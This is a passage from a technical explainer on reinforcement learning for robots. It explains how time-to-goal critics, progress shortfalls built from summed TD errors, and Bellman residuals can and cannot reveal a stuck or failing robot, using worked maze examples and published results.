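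The error arises when an accident ends the run. Training picks a future state h steps ahead with probability (1 − γ)γ^(h−1), and over an endless run these probabilities add up to 1. If the robot falls after L steps, only the states before the fall remain, and their probabilities add up to 1 − γ^L. Li and colleagues call the expected value of this total the survival mass. The standard method rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, which multiplies each of them by 1/(1 − γ^L). With γ = 0.99, this factor is 1.6 if the robot falls after 100 steps and 10.5 if it falls after 10.

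For example, suppose one action gets a walking robot to its goal at step 5, where it stays through step 10 and then falls. Another action gets it there at step 60 and keeps it there for good. The correct values are 0.056 for the fast action and 0.553 for the slow one. After rescaling, the fast action's value becomes 0.588 and the robot chooses it.

This bias may cause the trained robot to rush to its goal and fall soon afterwards. It may also prevent the robot from ever learning to stay upright, because early training data consist mostly of short runs that end in falls, and the method gives those runs too much weight.

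Li and colleagues compared their bias-corrected method with the standard one in 12 simulated tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The average time spent at the goal rose in all 12, modestly in three and sharply in nine. The table shows four of the tasks, with the standard method's result first in each pair.

| Task | Steps at the goal | Steps survived | Episodes that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
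| Four-legged robot, open ground | 276.8 → 684.0 | 422.1 → 910.8 | 87.2% → 81.0% |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 122.1 → 370.5 | 300.2 → 768.4 | 62.4% → 51.8% |
| Humanoid, open ground | 22.2 → 266.4 | 145.7 → 386.3 | 60.9% → 78.5% |
| Humanoid, large area with pitfalls | 8.2 → 474.1 | 111.8 → 646.5 | 30.8% → 66.7% |

In both four-legged tasks, the standard method reached the goal in more episodes than the corrected one, but its robots survived less than half as long. An evaluation that counted only arrivals would have favored the standard method, which is the wrong choice for anyone who wants the robot to stay upright. The size of the corrected method's gains partly reflects the test conditions, since Li and colleagues made the ground slippery and weakened the humanoid's joints to make falls more common. They derive the overestimate mathematically and show the effect of removing it.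 This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't measure how far a trained critic's values are from the true ones.

The correction has two parts: reweighting the critic's training data and adding the survival mass to the score used to train the policy. In a separate test with smaller networks on the humanoid's open-ground task, adding the survival mass alone raised the time at the goal from 13.8 to 288.7 steps, while reweighting alone raised it only to 28.3. Even a reweighted critic predicts which places the robot will visit before an accident, but not how soon the accident will come.

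A monitor that relies on such a critic can therefore miss the danger. The robot gets closer to its goal at every step, the predicted time decreases as it should, and the robot reaches the goal before falling. To warn of the accident, the monitor would need a separate prediction of survival, such as one from the small network that Li and colleagues train to estimate the survival mass.

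## Measuring progress against predicted time-to-goal

Detecting a stall requires knowing how fast the predicted time-to-goal should fall. If the critic counts steps, its prediction should fall by one with each step, so a goal that is 12 steps away now should be 11 steps away after the next move. The monitor adds up how far the prediction lags behind this schedule.

### The progress shortfall

Let d(t) be the predicted number of steps remaining after the robot has taken t steps. With a reward of −1 per step and no discount, d is simply −V. Putting this into the TD error gives

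δ(t) = V(s, g) − [ −1 + V(s′, g) ] = d(t + 1) + 1 − d(t).

The TD error is 0 if the prediction falls by one, 1 if it stays the same and 2 if it rises by one. When the monitor adds up the TD errors of k successive steps, every prediction except the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These cancel, which leaves

δ(t) + … + δ(t + k − 1) = k − [ d(t) − d(t + k) ].

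The right-hand side is the progress shortfall, which is the number of steps elapsed minus the drop in predicted time-to-goal. In this convention, lack of progress and accumulated TD error are the same number, so monitoring both provides no additional evidence of trouble.

The shortfall after k steps, measured from the start of the run, can also be written as [k + d(k)] − d(0). The k steps already taken plus the d(k) predicted steps remaining give the critic's current estimate of the whole trip's length. The shortfall is how much that estimate has grown since the robot set off.

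If a critic is accurate for the policy being run, its shortfall averages zero. Such a critic satisfies the Bellman equation, so each TD error averages zero, as does any sum of TD errors up to arrival at the goal. For step counts, the Bellman equation is the recursion that *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Venkattaramanujam, Crawford and colleagues, 2019) gives for the expected time to first reach a goal.

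A shortfall measured from the start can hide a later stall. Suppose the critic begins too pessimistic and its prediction falls from 30 to 10 in the first ten steps. The shortfall is then −10, and if the robot gets stuck, the shortfall takes another ten steps to return to zero. To avoid this, a monitor can keep a running total of the TD errors and reset it to zero whenever it turns negative. That total equals the largest shortfall over any stretch ending at the present step. It counts the stall from the first step, but it also picks up more chance fluctuation.

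### A wall that the critic does not see

Suppose the maze robot's goal lies behind a wall. The true route takes 40 steps, but the critic has learned too little about the wall and predicts 12. The robot drives straight toward the goal for nine steps, then pushes against the wall.

| Step | Predicted time-to-goal | TD error of the latest step | Shortfall since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | – | 0 |
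| 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 19 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

The critic is 28 steps too optimistic at the start, yet the shortfall is zero throughout the approach, so no threshold can make this signal react before step 10. The monitor compares the critic's predictions only with one another and with the clock, so a constant error cancels out. In a deterministic environment, on any run that eventually reaches the goal, the shortfall equals the decrease in the critic's over-optimism since the start.

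Now suppose the policy takes the corridor instead of the critic's shortcut. The robot arrives at step 40 with a predicted time of zero, so its shortfall is 40 − 12 = 28. This successful run ends with a larger shortfall than the stuck robot had at step 19. The shortfall is evidence that the critic's predictions don't fit the run, which is related to failure but can also happen when the robot reaches the goal.

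The shortfall also doesn't distinguish a stuck robot from a slow one. Twenty steps against a wall and forty steps at half the predicted rate of progress both produce a shortfall of 20. Recent predictions of time-to-goal help distinguish the two, since they stay flat when the robot is stuck and keep falling when it is slow.

### Whose steps the critic counts

The zero average depends on the critic predicting times for the policy the robot is running. If the critic instead predicts times for the best possible policy, the shortfall is positive whenever the robot takes a route longer than the shortest one. For the robot that took 60 steps where the shortest route took 40, the shortfall is 20.

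Many robot critics instead evaluate the policy that produced their training data. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (2025), for example, defines its value as minus the expected number of steps to the goal under a given policy. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) notes more generally that a value fitted to recorded outcomes is the value of the policy that collected them. A critic trained on recordings of a human operating the robot therefore predicts how long that operator would have needed.

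The opposite mismatch can hide a stall. Venkattaramanujam and colleagues recommend training their distance function on random movements, for reasons related to how the agent decides that it has reached a goal. But random movement is slow. In a straight corridor with a wall behind the start and a goal ten cells ahead, a robot that steps forward or back with equal chance needs 100 steps on average. A robot that drives straight there needs 10, so a perfect critic of the random policy gives it a shortfall of −90 on arrival.

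Their distance is also poorly suited to a monitor, which needs the one-way time, because its basic definition averages the trip out and the trip back. If a robot needs 2 steps to roll down a ledge and 40 to get back up, the distance is 21 in both directions, and a normal descent ends with a shortfall of −19.

Some critics predict seconds rather than steps. The model *RynnValue* (2026) uses a robot's observations and a written instruction to estimate the time remaining until the task is complete. The monitor then has to replace the 1 in the TD error with the number of seconds between two evaluations. According to the survey, *RynnValue* takes its training targets from timestamps, so its predictions reflect the recorded robot's speed and any pauses. If the recorded runs took 20 seconds and the operator limits the robot to half speed, a flawless run ends with a shortfall of 20 seconds.

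A monitor can also replace the critic's first prediction with a fixed schedule. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, do this for a robot policy that acts on camera images and written instructions. They fit a linear function that reads the policy network's internal activations and predicts the fraction of the run still to come, using only successful runs. Their score at step t is

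predicted fraction remaining − (1 − t/μ),

where μ is the average length of a successful run. Multiplying by μ gives [t + μ × predicted fraction] − μ. This is the growth in estimated trip length again, with the average run length in place of d(0).

The replacement suits a robot that repeats one task from similar starting positions, because the baseline no longer depends on a single prediction. It is a poor fit for a navigation robot, since goals 10 and 100 steps away would share a schedule. It would also delay detection in the wall example. If comparable runs took 40 steps on average and a designer applied the formula to the step-counting critic, the shortfall at step 19 would be 19 + 3 − 40 = −18 and would not reach 10 until step 47. Bhardwaj and colleagues do not penalize a run for being ahead of schedule, so the suspicious prediction of 12 steps would count in the robot's favor. Their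 own predictor is less exposed to this problem because its training labels start at 1 in every run, regardless of length.

### What follows for loops and for arrival

Two results follow from the telescoping sum by algebra alone. They are derivations, and neither rests on an experiment.

Suppose a robot returns to an earlier state after k steps without having reached the goal. If the critic receives the same inputs, it returns the same prediction, so d(t + k) = d(t) and the predicted time has not fallen. The shortfall around the loop is therefore k, whatever values the critic gives to the states along the way. In the two-cell loop with predictions of 6 and 7, the TD errors alternate between 2 and 0, so each two-step lap adds 2 to the shortfall. A robot pushing against a wall is in a loop of length one, so its shortfall grows by 1 each step.

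Real robots seldom return to exactly the same state. If the predictions at the start and end of the lap differ by at most e steps, the shortfall is at least k − e, so a small difference can reduce it only slightly.

This no longer holds if the critic's inputs change from lap to lap. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 35 robot manipulation tasks, includes recordings in which the robot repeats an action and returns to a scene that looks much the same, although more of the task is done. If a robot has to press a button three times, for example, a critic that sees only the current image can give the same prediction before each press, and the shortfall then rises on a run that is going well. The remedy is to give the critic a memory of what has happened, which makes its inputs differ between laps.

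In recordings of successful runs, elapsed time and progress rise together, so a critic with access to the history may learn to lower its predicted time simply because the recording has become longer. If such a critic were monitoring an agent stuck in a loop, its prediction would fall on every lap, and the monitor would wrongly report progress.

Liu and colleagues test for this shortcut by playing a successful recording forwards and then backwards as one continuous sequence. If a critic follows the task, its assessment should improve and then worsen. Models that scored well on forward progress and memory could still respond poorly when progress reversed. Across the benchmark's tests of tracking progress over time, the smaller version of *RynnValue* scored 43, against 90 for the best of the 17 models evaluated without task-specific examples. A model that outputs a time therefore may not track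 progress reliably. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* reports that *RynnValue*'s training already includes measures against temporal shortcuts, such as shuffling frames.

The forward-and-backward test is easy to repeat on one's own critic. Playing a recording of n steps forward and then backward forms a loop of 2n steps, so by the loop derivation the total shortfall should be 2n. A much smaller total suggests that the critic is responding to elapsed time.

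The arrival derivation assumes that the shortfall has never exceeded some limit c. After n steps, n − d(0) + d(n) is then at most c, so d(n) is at most d(0) + c − n. This bound falls by one every step and reaches zero at step d(0) + c. By then, either the shortfall has exceeded c or the predicted time-to-goal has reached zero. In the wall example with c = 5, that deadline is step 17, and the shortfall exceeds 5 at step 15.

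So a run can't go on indefinitely without either an alarm or a report of arrival. But the derivation doesn't establish where the robot is when the prediction reaches zero. If the critic had predicted 9 steps at the start and 0 at the wall, the shortfall would have stayed at zero until the critic falsely reported arrival. If the robot keeps acting there, the shortfall rises by one per step, because the prediction can't fall any further. If the system ends the run as soon as the critic reports arrival, the monitor can't observe this rise.

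Koprulu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis*, prove a result that shows what would close this gap. They combine goal values with demonstrations whose states serve as intermediate goals, and they assume a deterministic world and a value between 0 and 1. Their proof that the agent arrives in a finite number of steps requires that some action in every state raises the value by at least a fixed proportion, and that the value equals 1 at the goal and nowhere else. The value doesn't have to predict the number of steps accurately. A monitor can observe the value rising as the robot moves, but it cannot observe that no other state has a value of 1, which is the condition a false arrival violates.

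Some systems use the learned distance to decide when a run is over. Venkattaramanujam and colleagues ended an episode and counted the goal as achieved once the predicted distance fell below a threshold. They noticed that the region counted as "at the goal" grew during training when the distance function learned from the agent's own runs. As the agent got faster at reaching the edge of the region, the predicted distances from states outside it shrank, and more of those states fell below the threshold. They therefore prefer to train the distance function on random movements, which kept the region much smaller. In their own maze evaluations they measured arrival by straight-line distance, and a monitor's designer needs a similar check that doesn't rely on the critic.

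### The same stall under other reward conventions

A stall adds exactly one to the shortfall at each step only when the critic counts undiscounted steps. If the critic uses another convention, the TD error computed from its raw output is very different for the same stuck robot. The table gives the TD error per step while the prediction stays constant, with γ = 0.99 where a discount applies.

| Convention | Stalled at 3 predicted steps | Stalled at 100 predicted steps | Prediction fixed at "never" |
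|---|---|---|---|
| −1 per step, no discount | 1 | 1 | 0 in the binned version |
| −1 per step, discounted | 0.970 | 0.366 | 0 |
| 1 on arrival, discounted | 0.0097 | 0.0037 | 0 |
| Probability of success | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a discounted reward of −1 per step, the TD error of a stalled robot is 1 + (1 − γ)V, which equals γ^T when the predicted time to the goal is T steps. The error is close to 1 near the goal and shrinks with distance.

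With a reward of 1 on arrival, a stall gives a TD error of V − γV, or (1 − γ)V. At three predicted steps, this is only 0.0097, or −0.0097 in Gershman's opposite sign convention, so a threshold copied from a step-counting critic would never be crossed. Gershman treats the TD error before arrival as approximately the rate at which the value changes. This approximation gives zero for a stall because it leaves out the small (1 − γ)V term.

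The TD errors still contain this information, however. If the monitor weights the TD error at step i by γ^i, the sum over the first k steps telescopes to V(0) − γ^k V(k), where V(t) is the value after t steps. At step 19 of the wall example, this is 0.886 − 0.802, or about 0.085. The two values correspond to trips of 12 and 22 steps, so the sum reflects the same ten-step shortfall. It is usually simpler to convert each value to steps first and then compute the shortfall.

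A critic that predicts the probability of success has no such hidden signal. If it predicts 0.9 at every step of a stall, consecutive predictions are equal and the TD error is exactly zero. An error appears only when the run ends in failure and the 0.9 is compared with an outcome of 0, which is too late for a monitor. If the critic also takes the time left until a deadline as an input, a correct prediction has to fall toward zero as the deadline approaches, so the stall produces positive TD errors that add up to 0.9 along the way.

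If a critic keeps predicting that the agent will never reach the goal, its Bellman residual is also zero. With a reward of 1 on arrival, the value of an unreachable goal is 0, and γ × 0 = 0. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99, the value is −100, and −1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −100. In the binned critic of Eysenbach and colleagues, the training target shifts probability up by one bin per step, except that probability in the last bin, for N steps or more, stays there. A prediction with all its probability in the last bin therefore matches its target.

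A monitor that reads the last bin as exactly N steps counts a shortfall of one per step while the prediction stays at N, which can be a false sign of trouble. If N is 20 and the goal is 50 steps away, a robot on a perfect route has a constant prediction of 20 for its first 30 steps and accumulates a shortfall of 30. It is better to leave last-bin predictions out of the sum and record them separately.

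When the length of the trip is uncertain, the time decoded from the critic's value is always shorter than the true average, because discounting gives short trips more weight. Suppose the robot will need either 10 or 200 steps with equal chance, for an average of 105. A correct critic with a reward of 1 on arrival outputs the average of 0.99^10 and 0.99^200, which is 0.519, and this decodes to about 65 steps.

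This bias also affects the shortfall. If the first step reveals which trip it will be, the decoded prediction changes from 65 to either 9 or 199. The shortfall is then about −55 or +135, and it averages +40 even though the critic is correct. In value units, the average TD error would be zero. A designer must therefore choose between a signal in steps, which is easy to read but biased under uncertainty, and a signal in value units, which is unbiased but tiny and dependent on distance.

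A critic that predicts a distribution over step counts avoids the choice, because the monitor can take the mean directly, provided the last, catch-all bin holds little of the probability. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* shows such a distribution over five consecutive camera frames in which a robot slips and recovers. The distribution spreads into several peaks after the slip, covering both quick and slow recoveries, and narrows to a single peak again by the last two frames. The mean of a distribution with several peaks may be a duration that almost no run has, but it is the prediction that makes the shortfall average zero.

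### Checking the critic against steps already taken

The shortfall uses only predictions about the final goal. A goal-conditioned critic accepts any state as a goal, so a monitor can also query it about states whose distance is partly known. The following checks assume that the environment is deterministic and that the critic predicts shortest distances. In a stochastic environment, a lucky run can beat a correct prediction, so the checks can provide evidence of a critic error but can't prove it.

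The hindsight check compares the critic's predicted distance from the start to a state the robot has just reached with the number of steps the robot took to get there. Suppose the robot reached a bend in the corridor after 15 steps and the critic predicts 25. The shortest route is at most 15 steps, because the robot just travelled one of that length, so the prediction is at least 10 steps too long. A prediction of 8 steps would be inconclusive, because it may be too short or the robot may have taken a detour. The check can therefore prove only that a predicted distance is too long. It works for any pair of earlier and later states in the same run, which gives 5,050 pairs after 100 moves.

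Hindsight relabelling relies on the principle that a state the robot has reached must be reachable. Vélez García and colleagues extend this principle to sets of states. A run that brings a cube to a certain position also proves that the robot can reach the set of all states with the cube there. The principle could help explain why their robot arm's predicted distance stayed near its maximum while the arm moved the cube into place. A monitor could use the critic to estimate the distance from the start to the complete final state. If this estimate is also near the maximum, the critic is wrong, since the arm has just reached that state. If the estimate is about right, the overly detailed goal is the more likely explanation for the earlier high predictions.

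The waypoint check uses the triangle inequality. The shortest distance from s to g can't be longer than the route through some third state w:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g).

If the critic's predicted distances violate the triangle inequality, the direct distance is too long or at least one of the two legs is too short, but the violation alone doesn't show which. If the robot has travelled the two legs in m and n steps in recorded runs, the shortest direct distance is at most m + n steps, so any larger prediction is too long.

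Eysenbach and colleagues' route search already computes the distances this check needs. It stores the predicted distances between all pairs of waypoints once, finds the shortest routes among them, and uses the smaller of the direct prediction and the best route through the waypoints. With 1,000 waypoints, the stored distances take about a million evaluations of the critic. Each new state then needs about 1,000 more, as long as the goal stays the same. If the direct prediction is much longer than the best route, the predictions violate the triangle inequality. But taking a minimum over so many routes favors distances that are too short, so the gap may come from an underestimated distance between waypoints rather than an error in the direct prediction.

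In the wall example, the inequality is violated only when the monitor uses the robot's starting cell as the waypoint. With a waypoint in the corridor, the critic predicts 12 steps from the start to the goal directly and, if it is right about the corridor, 40 through the waypoint, so the inequality holds. Now suppose the critic correctly predicts 35 steps to the goal from a cell five steps along the corridor. Going back to the start takes 5 steps, and the critic predicts 12 more from there by the false shortcut, for a total of 17. Since 35 is more than 17, either the direct prediction is too long or the prediction for one leg of the detour is too short.

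No amount of past driving data can distinguish between the two. A completed trip shows that a route of a certain length exists, so it can prove that a predicted distance is too long, but not that it is too short. Proving that it is too short requires showing that no quicker route exists, which takes a map or a physical limit such as the robot's top speed. A speed limit would not reveal this wall, because 12 steps is exactly how long the straight line would take at top speed. Errors are even harder to detect in a critic that outputs an ordinary geometric distance between two learned representations, because its predictions satisfy the triangle inequality by construction, even when they are wrong.

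The shortfall has a similar limit for a critic that predicts shortest distances. A negative shortfall proves that the predictions are inconsistent, because the true distance can't shrink by more than one per step. If the prediction drops from 30 to 5 in one step, either the 30 was too long or the 5 is too short. Such a drop could occur when a robot reaches the entrance to a false shortcut. A positive shortfall doesn't prove an inconsistency, because the robot may have wasted steps.

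If a critic evaluates the policy being run, and both the policy and the world are deterministic, elapsed time eventually proves that a prediction was too short. The critic predicts that the robot at the wall will reach its goal at step 12. When the robot has not reached it by then, its true time-to-goal from the start is more than 12 steps, so the critic underestimated it. The shortfall at step 12 is 3.

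## What a Bellman residual shows about the critic, and what it hides

The progress shortfall adds up TD errors over a stretch of a run. A monitor can instead examine the errors one step at a time, or average their squares, and raise an alarm when the Bellman residual looks large. A large residual means the critic must be wrong at that state or just after it, but a small residual is much weaker evidence that the critic is right. The usual estimate, the mean squared TD error, can also be large when the critic is right but the environment is unpredictable.

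### A difference between two value errors

Let Δ(s) be the value error at state s. Fujimoto and colleagues show that the residual ε(s) is

ε(s) = Δ(s) − γ E[ Δ(s′) ].

The critic's estimate is the true value plus an error, Δ. The true values satisfy the Bellman equation, so they cancel in the residual and leave only the errors. The residual therefore measures how the error changes from one state to the next, and it gives little information about an error that stays the same.

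Suppose a critic's values are too high by 10 in every state. With γ = 0.99, the residual is 10 − 0.99 × 10 = 0.1. Without a discount, it is zero until the robot reaches the goal. If the critic's value is correct at the goal, the last step has a residual of 10, but this residual appears only if the robot gets there.

If a second critic's errors alternate between +1 and −1 from one state to the next, its residuals alternate between 1.99 and −1.99 with γ = 0.99. Its errors are a tenth the size of the first critic's, but its residuals are about 20 times as large.

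Fujimoto and colleagues use the identity to derive limits on the value error. If the average absolute residual over the states that the policy visits is 1 and γ is 0.99, the average absolute value error is between about 0.5 and 100. Errors that alternate in sign give the lower limit, 1/(1 + γ). A constant error gives the upper limit, 1/(1 − γ), which grows without bound as γ approaches 1.

The lower limit is the useful one for a monitor. If the residual at a state is 10, the value error must be at least 5 in size either there or at one of the possible next states. The residual doesn't show where the error is. For example, a step-counting critic may correctly predict 7 steps from one cell but predict 9 from the next, where the right answer is 6. The residual at the first cell is 3, although the critic's estimate there is correct.

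### Wrong values that satisfy the equation

Cancellation happens even if a designer knows the residual at every state, but Fujimoto and colleagues' second result concerns missing data. If a dataset lacks even one transition that the policy would go on to make, infinitely many wrong critics can have zero residual on every transition in it. Their example has two states and no rewards, so both true values are 0. The dataset contains only the step from the first state to the second. A critic that assigns C to the first state and C/γ to the second satisfies the Bellman equation on that step, however large C is.

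A robot that drives toward a wall its critic doesn't account for produces the same pattern. Suppose the critic with a discounted reward of 1 on arrival predicts 12 steps to a goal that the robot will never reach. The true value is 0 throughout the approach, but the critic's value rises from 0.886 at 12 predicted steps to 0.895 at 11 and 0.970 at 3. Each value is the previous one divided by 0.99, so the residuals for all nine transitions are zero. The residual first becomes nonzero when the robot pushes against the wall.

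Errors can still cancel when a monitor measures residuals on the robot's own trajectory. Missing data is less of a problem there, because the trajectory consists of states the policy reaches. In a deterministic world, a run that ends at the goal contains every transition that affects the values along its route. If all the residuals are zero and the critic is right at the goal, it is right at every state along the way. But a monitor has to judge runs that are still in progress, whose remaining transitions it has not yet seen.

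### Residuals and value errors in trained critics

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how far residuals and value errors diverge in five simulated locomotion tasks. In each task, they fixed an expert policy and trained critics to predict its returns. The simulator and policy were deterministic, so each TD error equaled the Bellman residual. To find the true value of a state and action, they reset the simulator to that point and ran the policy for 1,000 steps.

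They compared three training methods. Bellman residual minimization adjusts the critic to reduce the squared TD errors directly. Fitted Q-evaluation moves each estimate toward a target computed from a slowly changing copy of the critic. Monte Carlo training fits the critic to the returns that followed each state.

In one experiment, each critic learned from a single run of 1,000 transitions. The run contained every relevant transition, so missing data could not explain a mismatch. The table gives the average absolute residual, then the average absolute value error.

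| Task | Residual minimization | Fitted Q-evaluation | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.41, 23.39 | 0.76, 8.89 | 2.76, 2.75 |
| Hopper | 0.07, 5.54 | 0.12, 1.13 | 0.36, 0.50 |
| Walker2d | 0.16, 8.87 | 0.16, 1.92 | 0.19, 0.29 |
| Ant | 0.42, 16.02 | 0.20, 0.33 | 0.14, 0.15 |
| Humanoid | 0.12, 4.50 | 0.33, 0.30 | 0.09, 0.06 |

In HalfCheetah and Hopper, the critics with smaller residuals had larger value errors. In Walker2d, the three residuals were almost equal, but the largest value error was 30 times the smallest. In Ant, the residual ranked the critics correctly. Across all 15 critics, the ratio of value error to residual ran from 0.72 to 77, which is most of the range the theory allows.

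A larger experiment used a million transitions per critic and measured the Bellman residual and the value error on held-out data. When the data came from the expert policy itself, the Humanoid critic trained by residual minimization had a mean squared residual of 1.11 and a value error equal to 6% of the average true value. The critic trained by fitted Q-evaluation had a mean squared residual of 45.58 but a value error of 2%.

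The gap widened when the data came from a noisy version of the policy that took half its actions at random. Residual minimization then produced a critic that was almost perfectly consistent on data like its training data, with a mean squared residual of 0.07, but its value error was 63%. Fitted Q-evaluation had a mean squared residual of 483.69 and a value error of 10%. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) also reports that ranking critics by an observable Bellman criterion may not match their ranking by value error.

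The residual was more informative when Fujimoto and colleagues compared critics trained by the same method. On the expert policy's own runs, the correlation between residual and value error ranged from 0.74 to 0.99 for residual minimization. For fitted Q-evaluation, it ranged from 0.72 to 0.81 in four tasks but was only 0.11 in Humanoid, even after they removed the 30% of critics with the largest residuals as outliers. On data from a slightly noisy policy, the correlation for residual minimization was negative in all five tasks.

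This is mildly encouraging for run-time monitoring, where the critic stays fixed and the data come from the policy being run. However, the experiment compared many critics on the same states, whereas a monitor follows one critic through changing states. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a critic's residual rises in the states where that critic is wrong.

### Why squared TD errors mix faults with chance

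In a world with randomness, a monitor has to estimate the residual from TD errors, and squaring them mixes in the effects of chance.

Suppose the maze floor is so slippery that each of the robot's attempts to move forward succeeds half the time. The robot needs two attempts per cell on average, so a perfect step-counting critic predicts two steps for every remaining cell. When the robot moves, the prediction falls by 2 and the TD error is −1. When it slips, the prediction stays the same and the TD error is +1. The errors average zero, as they should, but their mean square is 1.

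Suppose the robot is stuck against a wall and the prediction never changes. Every TD error is +1, so the mean square is again 1. A monitor that tracks squared errors can't distinguish this robot from one on a slippery floor with a perfect critic.

Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, give the general relation for critics that learn the value of the best policy. The version for a fixed policy, at a single state, is

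E[δ²] = ε² + Var[ r + γ V(s′) ].

The mean squared TD error is the squared residual plus the variance due to chance in the next step. This is 0 + 1 on the slippery floor and 1 + 0 at the wall. If the floor becomes more slippery than it was in training, so that the robot slips 70% of the time, the residual rises to 0.4 but the variance falls to 0.84. The mean square is then 0.16 + 0.84, which is still 1. Collecting more data makes the estimate of the mean square more precise, but it can't distinguish these three cases because the true value is 1 in each.

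In this example, summing the TD errors with their signs distinguishes the wall from the slippery floor. After 25 steps, the sum averages about 0 on the slippery floor, with a standard deviation of 5, and is 25 at the wall. A robot with a perfect critic would reach 25 only by slipping 25 times in a row, which has a chance of about 1 in 34 million. By the telescoping identity, this sum is the progress shortfall, and a statistical test can use it to trigger an alarm. Milder faults take longer to detect. With the 70% slip rate, the expected sum after 25 steps is 10, only two of the original standard deviations above zero.

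Another remedy is double sampling: taking the same step twice from the same state, with independent outcomes, and multiplying the two TD errors. On the slippery floor with a perfect critic, the product is +1 or −1 with equal chance, so it averages zero. At the wall the product is always 1. The average product is therefore the squared residual, with no variance added. But as *Risk Bounds and Rademacher Complexity in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, this requires a simulator or a system that can return to its previous state, and usually neither is available. A designer with a simulator can replay the robot's recorded states in it, but the replay won't reveal the wall if the simulator doesn't include it.

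### Two mazes that produce the same data

Even unlimited data may not be enough to determine the Bellman residual if the critic's input omits part of the state. Sutton and Barto (2018) made this argument in *Reinforcement Learning*, and *Commit to the Bit* (2026) restates it. Two environments can produce identical sequences of observations and rewards but give the same critic different residuals.

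Two small mazes illustrate the point. In the first, the robot is one slippery cell from its goal, and each attempt succeeds half the time. In the second, two cells look identical to the robot's sensors, and the robot starts in either with equal chance. A step from the near cell always reaches the goal, while a step from the far cell leaves the robot in the near or far cell with equal chance.

In both mazes, half of all runs arrive after one step, a quarter after two, and so on, so no recording of what the robot senses can distinguish the mazes. The critic receives the same input at every step before arrival. Suppose it always predicts 2 steps to arrival. In the first maze, this prediction is correct and the residual is zero. In the second, the true times are 1 step from the near cell and 3 from the far cell. The residual is −1 in the near cell and +1 in the far cell, so the mean squared residual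 is 1.

The difference also affects training. The mean squared residual is smallest when the critic predicts 2 steps in the first maze and 1 step in the second. In the second maze, the residual in the far cell is +1 whatever the critic predicts, and a prediction of 1 makes the residual in the near cell zero. A prediction of 2 minimizes the mean squared value error in both mazes. Minimizing the true residual would therefore require information that the data don't contain, and in the second maze it would give a worse critic.

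TD errors of +1 and −1 may come from chance or from a critic that can't distinguish two places. A monitor that has only the critic's inputs can't tell which is the cause. If it also had the robot's position on a map, it could average the errors separately for each cell. Even without the position, it can detect a lasting stall, because the signed sum of the errors keeps growing whichever maze the robot is in.

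*Commit to the Bit* proposes a related quantity, the "Bellman risk", which depends only on observed features. It can be determined from data if the distribution of states stabilizes over time.

### Corrected estimates and the choice between critics

The best evidence that residuals are useful comes from offline policy selection. Here a designer has many trained critics, each with a policy that follows its ratings, and must choose one using recorded data, without running any of the policies. Earlier researchers tried the mean squared TD error for this and found it unreliable.

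Zitovsky and colleagues removed the variance term with a second network. For each critic, they trained this network to predict the Bellman target from the current state and action, where the target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Training on squared error makes the network learn the average target, so the difference between the critic and this network estimates the Bellman residual rather than the TD error. In a toy problem with four states, selecting critics by squared TD error quickly became less reliable as they added randomness, while selecting by the corrected estimate stayed stable.

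They then ranked up to 100 critics per dataset on four Atari games. A score of 0% means choosing the five worst policies, and 100% means choosing the five best. The corrected estimate scored 95% in Pong, 81% in Breakout, 69% in Asterix and 65% in Seaquest. The squared TD error scored lower in all four games, at 87%, 64%, 60% and 47%.

The method works only if at least one candidate has a small residual. Among the toy problem's candidates with large residuals, the one with the smallest residual had a return of 0.185, while the highest return was 0.953.

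In *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) give two conditions under which choosing the candidate policy with the smallest Bellman error leads to a good policy. The recorded data must cover what every candidate and an optimal policy would do. At least one candidate must also have a Bellman error near zero, and more data doesn't help if none does.

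Their counterexample is a critic whose values are exactly 100 times the correct ones. It ranks every action correctly, so its policy is optimal, but its Bellman error is huge. A second critic, with correct values plus some random noise, has a smaller Bellman error and so scores better by that measure, even though the noise can change which action has the highest value.

They also tested selection on Breakout and Seaquest, where no method consistently beat a random choice. In one set of Breakout critics, their Bellman-error method tended to pick the least-trained ones, probably because small outputs produce small residuals. For example, a critic that outputs 0 everywhere has zero residual until a reward arrives.

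This result is less favourable than Zitovsky and colleagues' scores on the same two games. Zitovsky and colleagues trained on 10 million transitions per dataset and included critics with low Bellman error among their candidates. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues used different candidates and 1 million transitions, split between training and selection. These differences fit the two conditions, but neither study isolates the cause.

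Neither study monitored a frozen critic during a run. In that setting there are no competing critics to compare, and the critic can have the wrong scale while its policy works perfectly. For example, a step-counting critic that always predicts half the true time still ranks every route correctly, so the robot takes the shortest one. But each step has a TD error of 0.5, so the shortfall grows throughout a successful run.

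The estimators can still be used for run-time monitoring. Before deployment, a designer can train a small network on recorded runs to predict the frozen critic's TD error from the state, action and goal. The network's output estimates the Bellman residual, which is the TD error averaged over random outcomes. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues found that predicting the TD error directly took less data than predicting the Bellman target in two simple control tasks, each tested with and without added randomness. The designer can choose the network's size by comparing accuracy on held-out runs.

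At run time, such a network could estimate the residual at a new state before the robot moves. However, its estimate reflects the environment at the time of the recordings. If someone has closed a door since then, the robot's TD errors at the door will change, but the network's estimate may not.

### Bellman calibration

Checking the residual at every state takes a lot of data. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose a weaker requirement. They group states by the critic's prediction and ask whether the average TD error within each group is zero:

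E[ V(s) − r − γ V(s′) | V(s) ] = 0.

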